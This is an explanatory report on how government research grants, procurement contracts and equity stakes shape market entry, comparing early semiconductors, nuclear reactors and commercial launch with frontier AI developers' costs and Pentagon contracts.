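# How government funding and procurement affect market entry in frontier technologies

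## How governments pay for new technology and what counts as entry

Governments are among the largest customers for new technology. They pay for research, order equipment that nobody has yet built, open laboratories and test ranges to private firms and, recently in the United States, buy shares in companies. The US Department of Defense (called the Department of War since 2025) invests more in research and development (R&D) than any other body in the world. It accounts for about 60% of federal R&D, according to *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), a study of US Air Force research awards. The state was the main customer for some industries when they began. Federal policy had its strongest direct influence on semiconductors, computers and software in their early years, when the federal government provided most of the money for R&D or for products, according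 to *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011).

An agency usually spends to get something specific, such as a lighter radar or a cheaper launch. But the winner of the award also gains experience, equipment and a customer it can cite to others, so the award changes the industry too. The same budget can help new firms enter or strengthen the firms already there.

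### What counts as entry

Entry means that a firm starts to supply a market it did not supply before. An incumbent is a firm already established in that market. Public programmes involve at least two markets, and people often use "entry" for both. A firm enters government supply when it starts selling to the state. It enters frontier development when it becomes able to build systems at or near the best current performance in its field. Staying at the frontier is a further achievement, because the best performance keeps improving.

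Palantir, an American software company, has achieved the first of these in artificial intelligence without the second. In July 2025 the U.S. Army (2025) merged 75 contracts into a single agreement under which it and other defence agencies may buy Palantir's products for up to ten years. The agreement caps spending at $10 billion but does not commit the agencies to spend that much. In November 2026 Poland signed a contract for the company's Maven Smart System, which supports military decisions with AI, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. The large language models inside Palantir's products come from other firms. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that the products were integrated with those of the AI developer Anthropic and would probably take in other models later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir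 Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). In *Open Models, Closed Environments*, the chip designer Nvidia describes its Nemotron models as a model layer for Palantir's government system. Palantir is arguably at the frontier of data integration, so any claim about entry at the frontier should name the field. However large these contracts grew, they would not increase the number of firms able to build leading AI models.

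The AI developers that signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2025 reached the frontier largely on private money before selling to the military.

A start-up can keep supplying governments after it stops competing to build the most advanced AI, so a count of government suppliers would miss its exit. Germany's Aleph Alpha is an example, although it is arguable whether it was ever at the frontier. In late 2023 it announced an investment of more than $500 million and became Europe's best-known hope for advanced AI independent of Silicon Valley. Less than a year later, Fortune (2024) reported that it had moved its business to software that helps companies and governments use AI models, whoever built them. It still planned to develop language models, but they were no longer the centre of its strategy. The Canadian developer Cohere then agreed to acquire it, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes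 over Aleph Alpha*. In Schwarz Digits' announcement of the deal, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive still presented it as a partner to public-sector customers.

Firm size is a poor proxy for newness when counting entrants. Howell and colleagues estimate that small firms already receive about a third of the Department of Defense's R&D money, yet the department complained that it had failed to bring in new firms with frontier technology. Official labels can also mislead. The department's category of "nontraditional" contractors includes Microsoft, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress.

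### The instruments

US law sorts public payments mainly by purpose. Under a chapter of the U.S. Code, *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency must use a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for the government's direct benefit or use. It must use a grant when it mainly wants to support a public purpose and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does expect to be substantially involved, it must use a cooperative agreement.

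A research grant is public money for research, with no promise to buy the result. A research contract pays for research that the agency itself wants done, often with a prospect of later purchases. Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) is a US programme of staged research awards to small firms. People commonly call it a grant programme, but Howell and colleagues argue that its defence awards are really research contracts because they carry an implicit possibility of larger orders. An initial award pays for a proof of concept and a larger one for a demonstration. The military can use the resulting technology only by signing a further contract outside the programme, and winning that contract is often a new firm's main goal.

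Under a purchase contract, the government buys a product or service, and the price terms determine who pays when the work costs more than expected. Suppose both sides expect a prototype to cost $100 million, plus $8 million in profit, but it actually costs $130 million. Under a firm fixed price of $108 million, the supplier loses $22 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, if the agency approves the overrun, the government pays $138 million and the supplier still earns its $8 million. An older version of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most US federal purchasing, describes a range from fixed-price contracts, where the contractor has full responsibility for costs, to cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, where it has minimal responsibility, with incentive contracts in between.

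The *FAR Overhaul*, which revises the Federal Acquisition Regulation, makes fixed prices the default. It allows cost-plus terms only where the agency cannot define its requirements well enough, or estimate costs accurately enough, for any fixed price. Cost-plus suppliers must also have an accounting system that can separate the contract's costs from their other costs. Both forms can hinder start-ups, which may not survive a large loss on a fixed-price contract and may lack the accounting system for a cost-plus one.

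An other transaction agreement avoids most of these rules. The Department of Defense uses it chiefly for prototypes, and officials and firms can negotiate the terms from a blank page. Congress attached conditions. At least one of the following must hold:

- a nontraditional contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all significant participants are small or nontraditional firms;
- government and industry share the cost in a specified way;
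- a senior official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

An incumbent can meet the participation condition by bringing in a partner. GAO found that annual commitments under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, and that ten recipients accounted for about 57% of the money between 2021 and 2024. That figure overstates the concentration because four of the ten manage consortia, and the largest of these passed most of its money on to members. The department lacks aggregated data on nontraditional firms' participation, so it is unknown how much of the total reached newcomers.

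The newest funding tool in the United States is the equity stake, in which the government buys part of a company. Washington had generally avoided such stakes for decades in favour of grants and tax incentives (Harrell, 2025, *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*). *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) counts 37 deals, worth $27.6 billion, announced between January 2025 and the end of July 2026. They include a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, an incumbent. These stakes are harder for outsiders to track than grants. Fortune (2026) reported in July that no public securities filings exist for the government's stakes in privately held companies, and that federal budget rules record the purchases as spending but barely recognise the returns. President Trump reportedly also discussed stakes in private AI firms, though the White House had released no details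 by July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Finally, a government can offer firms access to public facilities, such as time on a state-owned computer or use of a test range. This can spare firms from building their own, even without any money changing hands.

### How public money acts on entry

Public funding affects entry most directly by covering fixed costs, such as factories and test equipment, that a firm must pay before it can sell anything. This can make entry possible for firms that couldn't otherwise afford it, but only if they receive the money. By 1953 the Department of Defense was paying for pilot production lines for transistors. Mowery lists the operators as AT&T, General Electric, Raytheon, Sylvania and RCA, all of which were established companies.

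With guaranteed demand, a firm can justify spending its own money because it expects orders, even if none have been placed yet. Mowery compares the prospect of large military contracts to a prize that led Texas Instruments to invest its own funds in the integrated circuit before the large government purchases of the 1960s.

Investors also treat an award as a sign of quality. A start-up that wins one of the Air Force's open competitions can show venture capitalists that a large customer is interested, and Howell and colleagues find that such wins raise the chance of later venture funding. It is hard to tell how much of this effect comes from the signal and how much from the cash. Howell and colleagues cite a study of European research grants by Santoleri and colleagues, which found strong gains in investment and patenting and attributed them to the funding rather than the signal. Share prices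 offer cruder evidence of how investors respond to government equity stakes. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Intel's shares rose more than 300% in the year after the first report of a possible government stake, and that those of the rare-earth producer MP Materials rose 87% after a $400 million defence investment. The government cannot have caused all of those rises, but a higher share price lets the chosen firm raise capital more cheaply, a benefit that rivals the government passed over do not get.

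Some awards also give the supplier access to data or classified information. A supplier working inside a ministry may learn how soldiers or analysts use a system, which outsiders can only guess. How much this helps the supplier depends on the terms of the award. In the arrangement NVIDIA describes, agencies improve the models with data from their own use and keep control of both the data and the models, so the supplier should gain less of an advantage. SBIR gives newcomers no way into classified work, because none of its projects are classified.

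However, public money can also crowd out private spending by replacing money that firms would have spent anyway. For example, a firm that planned to spend $10 million on a project might receive $4 million from the state and cut its own contribution to $6 million, leaving the project no bigger than before. The evidence on defence research suggests that public funding instead increases private spending on average. *The intellectual spoils of war?* (Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti, 2023) used data on industries in OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) and on French firms. Because governments may favour industries that were going to grow anyway, the study used predicted changes in defence R&D to isolate the effect of the public money. It found that a 10% rise in government-funded R&D led to a 5% to 6% rise in privately funded R&D.

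That result concerns the amount of research, not the number of firms doing it, so it is limited evidence about entry. If incumbents receive the money and respond by spending more of their own, total research rises, but so does the lead that a newcomer must overcome. Work by Belenzon and Cioaca, cited by Howell and colleagues, supports this concern. It attributes the extra private spending to the prospect of later government orders awarded without competition, so firms may be spending more because they expect to face no rivals.

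### Why a single large buyer is different

In an ordinary market, a new firm that fails to persuade one customer can try others, and a few adventurous buyers may be enough to keep it alive. In a market with one dominant buyer, which economists call a monopsony, a rejected firm has no such alternative. Defence is the standard example. Howell and colleagues describe it as a narrow market whose buyer may tolerate high risk and, in the United States, can spend immense sums on what succeeds. A single contract from that buyer can make a company successful, which few civilian customers could do.

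When a government is the only customer, its internal rules also become conditions of entry for the whole market. If it requires a special accounting system, every supplier needs one. Its purchases today affect which firms can bid next time, so the number of suppliers depends partly on its own decisions. A supplier that has invested in a product only the government will buy has little power to resist when asked for a lower price. A cautious firm that foresees this may decide not to invest.

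Companies that sell dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, depend less on government buyers. In early 2026, the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from government contracts, Bloomberg Law reported. Anthropic sued, and it still had private customers, whereas a maker of missile parts would have had no market left.

### The learning curve and lock-in

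A large order does more than pay for the goods. For many products the cost of each unit falls as the producer's total output grows, a pattern called the learning curve. The engineer Theodore Wright described it in 1936 for aircraft. The usual formula is

c(Q) = c(1) × Q^(-b)

where Q is the total number of units made so far, c(1) is the cost of the first unit, c(Q) is the cost of unit number Q, and b measures how fast costs fall. Doubling output from Q to 2Q multiplies the cost by 2^(-b), whatever the starting point. If costs fall 20% with each doubling, then 2^(-b) = 0.8, and b = −log(0.8)/log(2), or about 0.32. A first unit costing $100 million implies $80 million for the second, $64 million for the fourth and about $51 million for the eighth. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls 2^(-b) the progress ratio and 1 − 2^(-b) the learning rate, here 20%. Other works, such as *Extension of the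 fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which applies the curve to fusion plants, write the exponent as a negative number, with the same meaning.

The important comparison for entry is between firms' costs. With b at 0.32, an incumbent that has made ten times as many units as a newcomer produces its next unit for a little under half the newcomer's cost. A public order narrows that gap if it goes to the newcomer and widens it if it goes to the incumbent.

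The formula describes a correlation, but the cause can run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, tested this with US production in the Second World War, when military need rather than price drove orders. Production also rose and then fell, which helped separate the effect of experience from that of time. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. Across the data, which included unit costs for more than 500 military products, growing experience accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs, and a general trend over time for the other half. The version published in 2022 reached the same rough split.

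So orders do lower costs, but a curve fitted without this correction can overstate their effect. Newcomers may be able to use progress that comes from outside a firm's own production, which would make the incumbent's real lead smaller than the simple formula implies. Products also varied widely, so a funder cannot assume that 20% applies to the one it is buying. The size of the order relative to the factory may also matter. Ilzetzki found in *Learning by Necessity* that wartime aircraft orders raised productivity most in plants that were short of capacity.

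Where learning is strong, an early choice can lead to lock-in, where switching supplier or design costs so much that the first choice persists. Filling the first order lowers the winner's costs, which helps it win the second order and lower its costs again. Procurement rules can also cause lock-in without any learning. According to GAO, the Department of Defense may give a firm production work without another competition once the firm has completed a prototype under a competitively awarded other transaction agreement. Repeated small awards can have a similar effect. In the Air Force's conventional SBIR competitions, where officials specified the product in detail, Howell and colleagues found that winning raised a firm's chance of winning further SBIR awards but had no positive effect on its chance of selling the technology to the military outside the programme.

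## Estimating the cost of entry and the government's share of demand

Before choosing how to pay, a public funder needs rough estimates of what a new firm must spend to enter the market and how much of that spending, or of later demand, would come from the government. An award can decide whether a firm exists if it covers half the cost of entry, but it will rarely change who enters if it covers only a hundredth.

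### What an entrant has to pay for

Most entrants face some mix of six costs: developing the product, building a plant, making early units at a loss while they learn, hiring specialist staff, acquiring data and complying with security rules. The relative size of these costs varies widely. For a small software firm selling to a defence ministry, compliance may cost more than developing the product.

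The cost of learning is easy to overlook because it seldom has its own budget line. In the earlier example of a 20% learning curve, the first unit costs $100 million and the eighth about $51 million. An incumbent that has made eight units can charge $51 million without losing money. A newcomer that matches this price loses $49 million on its first unit, $29 million on its second and about $125 million over its first eight. If the funder pays only for development, the newcomer must find that $125 million elsewhere. The loss is larger if the incumbent's costs keep falling, and smaller if the newcomer can copy what the incumbent learned.

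The effect of a public award depends more on the gap between the cost of entry and what investors, lenders and customers would pay anyway than on the total cost. Suppose entry costs $500 million. If private backers will put up $450 million, a public award of $60 million can bring the firm into the market. If they will put up only $100 million, the same award is not enough by itself. If they would have paid the full $500 million, the award risks crowding them out.

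### What entry costs in frontier AI

People usually quote the price of the final training run, the computation that produces a finished model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026. In these estimates, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The underlying database covers only some models, so the true maximum may be higher.

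Most development spending comes before that run, as developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. If an entrant's share fell between the lowest and highest of these, it would spend $1.3 billion to $3.1 billion on R&D computing in total for a $300 million final run.

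Much of this exploratory spending is AI's version of the learning cost. A follower may avoid some of it by copying methods that the leaders have shown to work, in which case final runs should take up a larger share of its computing budget. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, so a funder has little basis for assuming that followers spend much less.

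The plant is a data centre, and a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A separate Epoch AI estimate is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Most entrants would rent instead. A landlord would normally want to recover at least the full annual cost of owning the site, which Epoch AI models at $8.5 billion per gigawatt. An estimate should include either the construction cost or the rent, since adding both counts the same machines twice.

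Renting removes the construction bill but can bring long commitments. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the company's stock-market prospectus, reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026. But it had signed seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which it cannot cancel. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that an amended filing a week later put the company's expected spending over the coming years at more than $895 billion, most of it on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030.

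Current spending is lower but still runs to tens of billions of dollars a year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. These sums include the cost of running models for paying customers, so a firm without customers would need less.

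Estimates of the cost of entry go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If those rates held and a public programme took two years to go from budget request to award, the two companies would by then be spending about nine to sixteen times as much as when officials decided how much to request.

The costs of staff, data and compliance are harder to estimate. In an older study, Epoch AI attributed 29% to 49% of the cost of developing frontier models to R&D staff, and most of the rest to hardware. Computing bills have grown so much since then that this split may no longer hold. Epoch AI also could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. The computing bill already includes part of the cost of data, because developers use computing to generate data. Security compliance mainly affects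 entry to government supply, because developers need a security clearance to work on classified systems but not to reach the frontier.

### Four fields compared

The table compares frontier AI with three fields in which public money helped create an industry. Dollar amounts are approximate and not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices have risen about elevenfold since the early 1960s.

| Field and period | Government's share | Size of the entry cost | Who else would pay |
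|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits, 1962 | All US sales, then about $4 million a year | A few million dollars; Fairchild Semiconductor started in 1957 with about $1.4 million | Parent companies; computer makers once prices fell |
| Power reactors, 1954–57 | Most of the cost of Shippingport, the first full-scale US civilian nuclear plant | About $70 million for the plant | An electricity company, which gave the site, the turbine plant and $5 million towards the reactor |
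| Commercial cargo launch, 2006–12 | A little under half the development cost of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and Dragon capsule | About $850 million for both | SpaceX's founder, investors and satellite customers |
| Frontier AI, 2025–26 | Two Pentagon ceilings equal to about 2% of two leading developers' annual revenue in 2025, and 0.4% by July 2026 | $40 billion to $50 billion a year in computing at each of the two | Investors, lenders and private customers |

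For chips and AI, the government's share is its purchases relative to sales, while for reactors and cargo launch it is the portion of development costs the government paid. This difference matters to an entrant because development money arrives before there is a product, while most revenue from orders comes later.

In 1962 a chip firm could start on a few million dollars, and the government was the whole market for integrated circuits, so military orders could decide which firms survived. A power reactor cost far more, and electricity companies were reluctant to bear the full risk of the first large plant. Their reluctance soon eased. By 1960 the privately financed Dresden plant in Illinois was operating, so public money was indispensable for construction for only a short time.

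The leading AI developers have plenty of backers besides the government. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Lenders have also been willing to bet on future sales. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for Anthropic's data centres, much of it arranged before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. A company in this position has no obvious need for a government grant.

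### Working out the AI ratio

In 2025 the Department of Defense signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic worth up to $200 million each. The two companies had reached $100 billion in combined annualised revenue by July 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Annualised revenue is the recent pace of sales scaled up to a full year. The calculation is

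(2 × $200 million) ÷ $100 billion = 0.4%

With the higher revenue estimate of about $120 billion that Axios (2026) reported, the result is 0.33%.

If anything, this overstates the contracts' share of revenue. Orders may fall well short of the ceilings, and the ceilings cover several years while the revenue figure covers one. If the department spent the full $400 million evenly over two years, its share of annual revenue would be 0.2%. Anthropic is also unlikely to collect its full half, because the Trump administration has barred it from government contracts.

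The choice of date has the opposite effect, because both companies were much smaller when they signed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. Rubio-Licht gives Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of that year as $1.4 billion, which implies an annual rate of $5.6 billion. The two ceilings come to about 2% of the combined total. Tully reports that Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, so for Anthropic alone, $200 million was nearly 9% of a year's sales at that pace. Such an agreement may have seemed well worth pursuing in mid-2025, even though it looks trivial in late 2026.

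The 0.4% leaves out other agencies and developers, as well as models that officials use through suppliers such as Palantir, so it is not the government's share of all demand for AI. Counting some of these would raise the figure, but not to anywhere near the government's share of the early chip market. Even if the Army's entire $10 billion Palantir agreement went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which it won't, it would add $1 billion a year over ten years, or 1% of their revenue. The government would have to buy $10 billion of their services every year to account for a tenth of that revenue.

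### Influence beyond the government's share

It is tempting to infer that a customer this small has little influence. Events in 2026 suggest otherwise.

In March, Anthropic's lawyer told a court that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts after the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center*. Anthropic was asking the court for relief, so it had reason to stress the damage, and some of those customers may have stayed. Its sales kept growing. Tully's figures imply that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, but the designation did not push Anthropic out of the market. It would be more dangerous for a little-known start-up with only a few customers.

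Some of the pressure came through other companies, because the designation required firms to stop using Anthropic's Claude models in work directly connected with the department. Microsoft warned the court that technology companies would have to change products and contracts immediately. The government can therefore affect sales outside its own budget. Axios also notes that the department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and that its contract terms can in practice become rules outside military work.

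A revenue ratio also leaves out the access to classified work that a contract may bring and any advantage that access gives the supplier in later competitions.

The government can also affect a company's sales through powers other than procurement. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. For a time, the restrictions hurt the company's sales of those models more than cancelling a $200 million agreement could have.

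Governments can also restrict trade in advanced chips, and public authorities decide on building permits and grid connections. If a developer had already spent $38 billion on a one-gigawatt site and then waited a year for power, interest at 5% would cost it $1.9 billion, more than nine times the Pentagon ceiling.

The ratio does support the narrower conclusion that purchases of this size cannot pay for entry at the AI frontier. A government that wants more frontier developers may achieve more by speeding up permits or securing chips for newcomers than by signing another $200 million agreement.

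### What $200 million means for a small entrant

An award of $200 million is large for a small developer. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D computing in the year that Denain and Wu examined, and Z.ai spent $216 million, so the award would have covered all of MiniMax's spending and more than 90% of Z.ai's. It would have covered only 4% of OpenAI's in 2024, and at Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026 it would last less than two days. An award of this size can therefore create a new model developer, or a new supplier to government, without creating a new frontier developer. The same is true of public computing schemes, which give developers machine time instead of cash.

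The form of the award also matters more to a small firm. A start-up cannot pay its staff or data-centre rent out of a contract's maximum value, and lenders have little reason to accept that value as security if the agency has promised no minimum order. So a guaranteed order for $50 million may help a start-up enter the market more than an agreement worth up to $200 million.

A start-up that wins government contracts faces a different risk, which is dependence on one customer. If a company with $20 million a year in private sales began receiving $100 million a year from the Department of Defense, the department would provide 83% of its revenue, and the company probably could not survive losing that business.

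## Choosing between research grants and purchases

An agency that wants a new product can fund firms' research or promise to buy the product from whoever succeeds. A firm keeps its research grant even if the work fails. Purchase money comes only after the product works, so a firm relying on it must finance the development itself or find someone who will. Officials award grants by choosing between proposals, which tends to help firms that already have laboratories and a track record. When officials buy a product, they can judge the product itself, which gives an unknown firm a better chance if it can stay in business long enough to develop one.

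The US government did both in the early semiconductor industry, and the two kinds of money went largely to different firms.

### Who got the research money in 1959

In the late 1950s, federal money covered nearly a quarter of the semiconductor industry's R&D, according to figures Mowery takes from a 1971 study by John Tilton. New firms received 22% of federal semiconductor research contracts in 1959 but made 63% of the industry's sales. The other 78% of the research money went to Western Electric, an AT&T affiliate, and eight established makers of vacuum tubes, the devices that transistors replaced. New firms, however, made 69% of semiconductor sales to the military. These last details come from a history by Mowery and Nelson that Ran (2007) quotes in *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises in the Development of U.S. Electronics*.

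"New" here means new to semiconductors. Texas Instruments had moved in from other lines of business, and former employees of established electronics companies founded most of the others. The awards were research contracts, not grants, but as with grants, officials had to pick the recipients before there was a product to test.

Missing out on research money may not have hurt the new firms much. Mowery and Nelson argue that companies made all the major transistor breakthroughs privately, with the military among their intended customers. The Air Force paid Westinghouse and the Army paid RCA to work on miniaturising circuits. Both programmes failed, and Mowery and Nelson suggest that the work may have helped put the two companies behind when integrated circuits arrived.

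### How missile and spacecraft orders acted as a prize

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments made an integrated circuit by hand in September 1958. The military paid for little of this work. Robert Noyce of Fairchild, a venture-backed start-up, worked out how to manufacture such circuits, and the company filed for a patent in July 1959. Texas Instruments was motivated partly by the prospect of military orders, which Mowery likens to a prize, but it also saw the commercial potential from the beginning and built a demonstration computer to show how many components the new circuits could save.

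Integrated circuits at first cost too much for ordinary buyers, according to *The Integrated Circuit* from History of Computer Communications. Two government programmes bought them anyway. NASA needed them for the Apollo spacecraft's computer after President Kennedy announced in May 1961 the goal of landing on the moon, and the Air Force needed them for the guidance computer of its Minuteman nuclear missile. Texas Instruments won a contract in the autumn of 1962 to develop and produce 13 custom circuits for Minuteman II, according to the Computer History Museum. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user. Texas Instruments had largely funded the invention itself, but the government helped pay to turn it into usable parts.

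These orders let firms produce in quantity. Tilton estimated that production costs fell 20% to 30% with each doubling of cumulative output. At those rates, an eightfold increase in output cuts unit costs by about half to two-thirds. Wartime production data suggest that some of the fall would probably have come with time anyway. In 1964 a start-up, Scientific Data Systems, shipped the first computer to use integrated circuits, five years before IBM did.

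The yearly figures show private buyers arriving. The last column is the total minus the government's purchases.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | To the federal government ($ million) | Government share | To other buyers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
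| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

Government spending on the circuits rose every year, and its share fell only because private demand grew faster. Another series that Mowery reproduces has the same total for 1965 but a government share of 55%, which fell to 10% by 1978. In both series, the industry went from depending on a single customer in 1962 to selling mostly to others within about five years.

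### Whether the purchases caused the entry

Government orders for integrated circuits cannot explain how the new firms got into the semiconductor industry, because they already had 63% of sales in 1959, three years before the Minuteman II contract. Earlier government purchases may have helped. Texas Instruments brought out a silicon transistor in 1954, and the armed forces quickly adopted it for radar and missiles. But private customers were evidently buying from new firms too. If the military bought half of all semiconductors in 1959, the shares above imply that new firms made 57% of sales to everyone else.

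The new firms had other advantages. AT&T, under antitrust pressure, licensed its transistor patents cheaply. People who knew the technology were also willing to move. Gordon Teal left AT&T's Bell Labs for Texas Instruments, and eight of William Shockley's recruits left his company to start Fairchild. Brock's *An Existential Entrepreneur* describes how the military also paid for research and new manufacturing technology, and cared little about price as a customer. These factors make it hard to isolate the effect of military orders.

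Large public orders evidently do not bring in start-ups by themselves. The same government was buying computers in the same decade, yet by 1954 companies already established in office equipment and consumer electronics dominated that industry. One of them had bought the small firm of J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had built one of the first electronic computers. Mowery reports that expected federal sales influenced IBM's decision on whether to put its model 650 into full-scale development. IBM had forecast sales of 250 machines, 50 of them to the federal government.

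The comparison with Europe suggests that it matters more whom the government is willing to buy from. Western European defence ministries gave most of their research money and orders to established defence suppliers, and large integrated producers dominated European electronics. The US military was willing to give substantial contracts to firms with little or no history of supplying it. But Franco Malerba, whom Mowery quotes, points out that American support was also much larger, and that Britain was retreating from missiles and space while the United States was pushing ahead. European research contracts also put less weight on development, and more of the money went to government and university laboratories. Any of these differences could have held back European entrants.

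The best evidence would compare firms that won military orders with similar firms that did not. Ran looked for such data and found them unsatisfactory or non-existent. Without them, the most defensible reading is that military orders better explain how fast the new chip firms grew than why they existed.

### What research grants do for start-ups

The evidence on research grants is much stronger. SBIR awards from the US Department of Energy are a good test of research money alone, because that department does not buy the resulting technology, whereas the Department of Defense often does. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) evaluated the Energy awards with a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff for winning.

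Energy officials run competitions on narrow topics, such as solar-powered desalination, and rank the applicants with help from outside reviewers. A separate office then decides how many awards to make, so the officials do not know the cutoff when they rank the applicants. If the office funds two projects, the firms ranked second and third are probably much alike, but only the second-ranked firm gets the money. Comparing how such pairs do later gives an estimate of the award's effect. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier draft of the study, reports that a competition had about ten applicants and 1.7 winners on average.

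A first-stage award of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later winning venture capital from 10% to 19% and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. The revenue result may matter more for entry, since a firm can raise capital before it has supplied anyone. The effect on venture funding was largest for the youngest firms and most robust in immature markets such as solar and wind power.

Howell also tested whether investors were reacting to the award as a mark of quality. If they were, higher-ranked firms should have been more successful later, but they were not. The better explanation is that the money paid for a prototype, which investors could then judge for themselves. Oscilla Power, a wave-energy company in Seattle, won its first award in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November, which its chief executive credited to the proof-of-concept work. The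 European study by Santoleri et al. tested the quality signal directly and found that firms that received an official quality stamp without any money did no better afterwards. It also found that the grants increased the rate at which people started new firms in the surrounding regions and sectors, which is closer to direct evidence of entry than anything in Howell's results.

Howell found that the second-stage awards of up to $1 million had a tiny or even negative effect on venture funding, although the estimates are imprecise. Part of the reason is that almost 40% of first-stage winners did not apply for the second stage, and an unusually large number of these had venture backing, as Howell explains in the NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. The rules excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors, so many of the most promising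 firms had already left the applicant pool.

*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) found that second-stage awards doubled a firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. That result lost statistical significance once the sample included previous winners, and the awards had no significant effect on employment or revenue. Too few firms applied to compare near misses, so Howell compared winners with losers, which is a weaker method. But winners were probably better firms to begin with, which should have made the awards look more effective than they were. The weaker method is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of a significant effect on revenue.

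Each earlier SBIR award a firm had won reduced the effect of a first-stage award on its patents by 20%.

These results come from small energy firms and may not apply to other firms. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025), in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, find that SBIR firms generally pursue very different strategies from venture-backed firms. The size of the awards also limits what they can fund. Cohen et al. (2026) give the current maximums as $305,000 for the first stage and $2 million for the second. A first-stage award is enough to test a device in the sea, but even a second-stage award is less than 1% of the cost of a $300 million training run for a frontier AI model. In that field, such a grant could pay for testing a new method but not for building a competitive model.

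### Research contracts with a purchase behind them

Some research contracts carry an unwritten expectation that the winner will also get the production work. In *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, Belenzon and Cioaca (2021) studied how this expectation affects private research. They matched federal contracts from 1980 to 2015 with publicly traded American firms. To isolate the contracts' effect, they used shifts in agency budgets and government demand to predict which firms would receive more contracts. They estimate that an extra $10 million in research contracts led a firm to spend $4.7 million more of its own money on R&D. The firms published more scientific papers and employed more renowned scientists, but they did not patent more.

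The later orders are a plausible reason. Contractors in the sample received an average of $93 million a year in purchase contracts, compared with $18 million in research contracts. A firm may be willing to lose money on research to win the production orders. In 2021, after NASA chose only SpaceX to continue developing a lunar lander, Blue Origin offered to cover up to $2 billion of the costs itself to stay in the competition.

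Belenzon and Cioaca had to infer this motive because the research contracts do not include the promise and the data do not link production orders to the research behind them. But the extra private spending shrank over the decades as the government separated research from production, as their explanation predicts.

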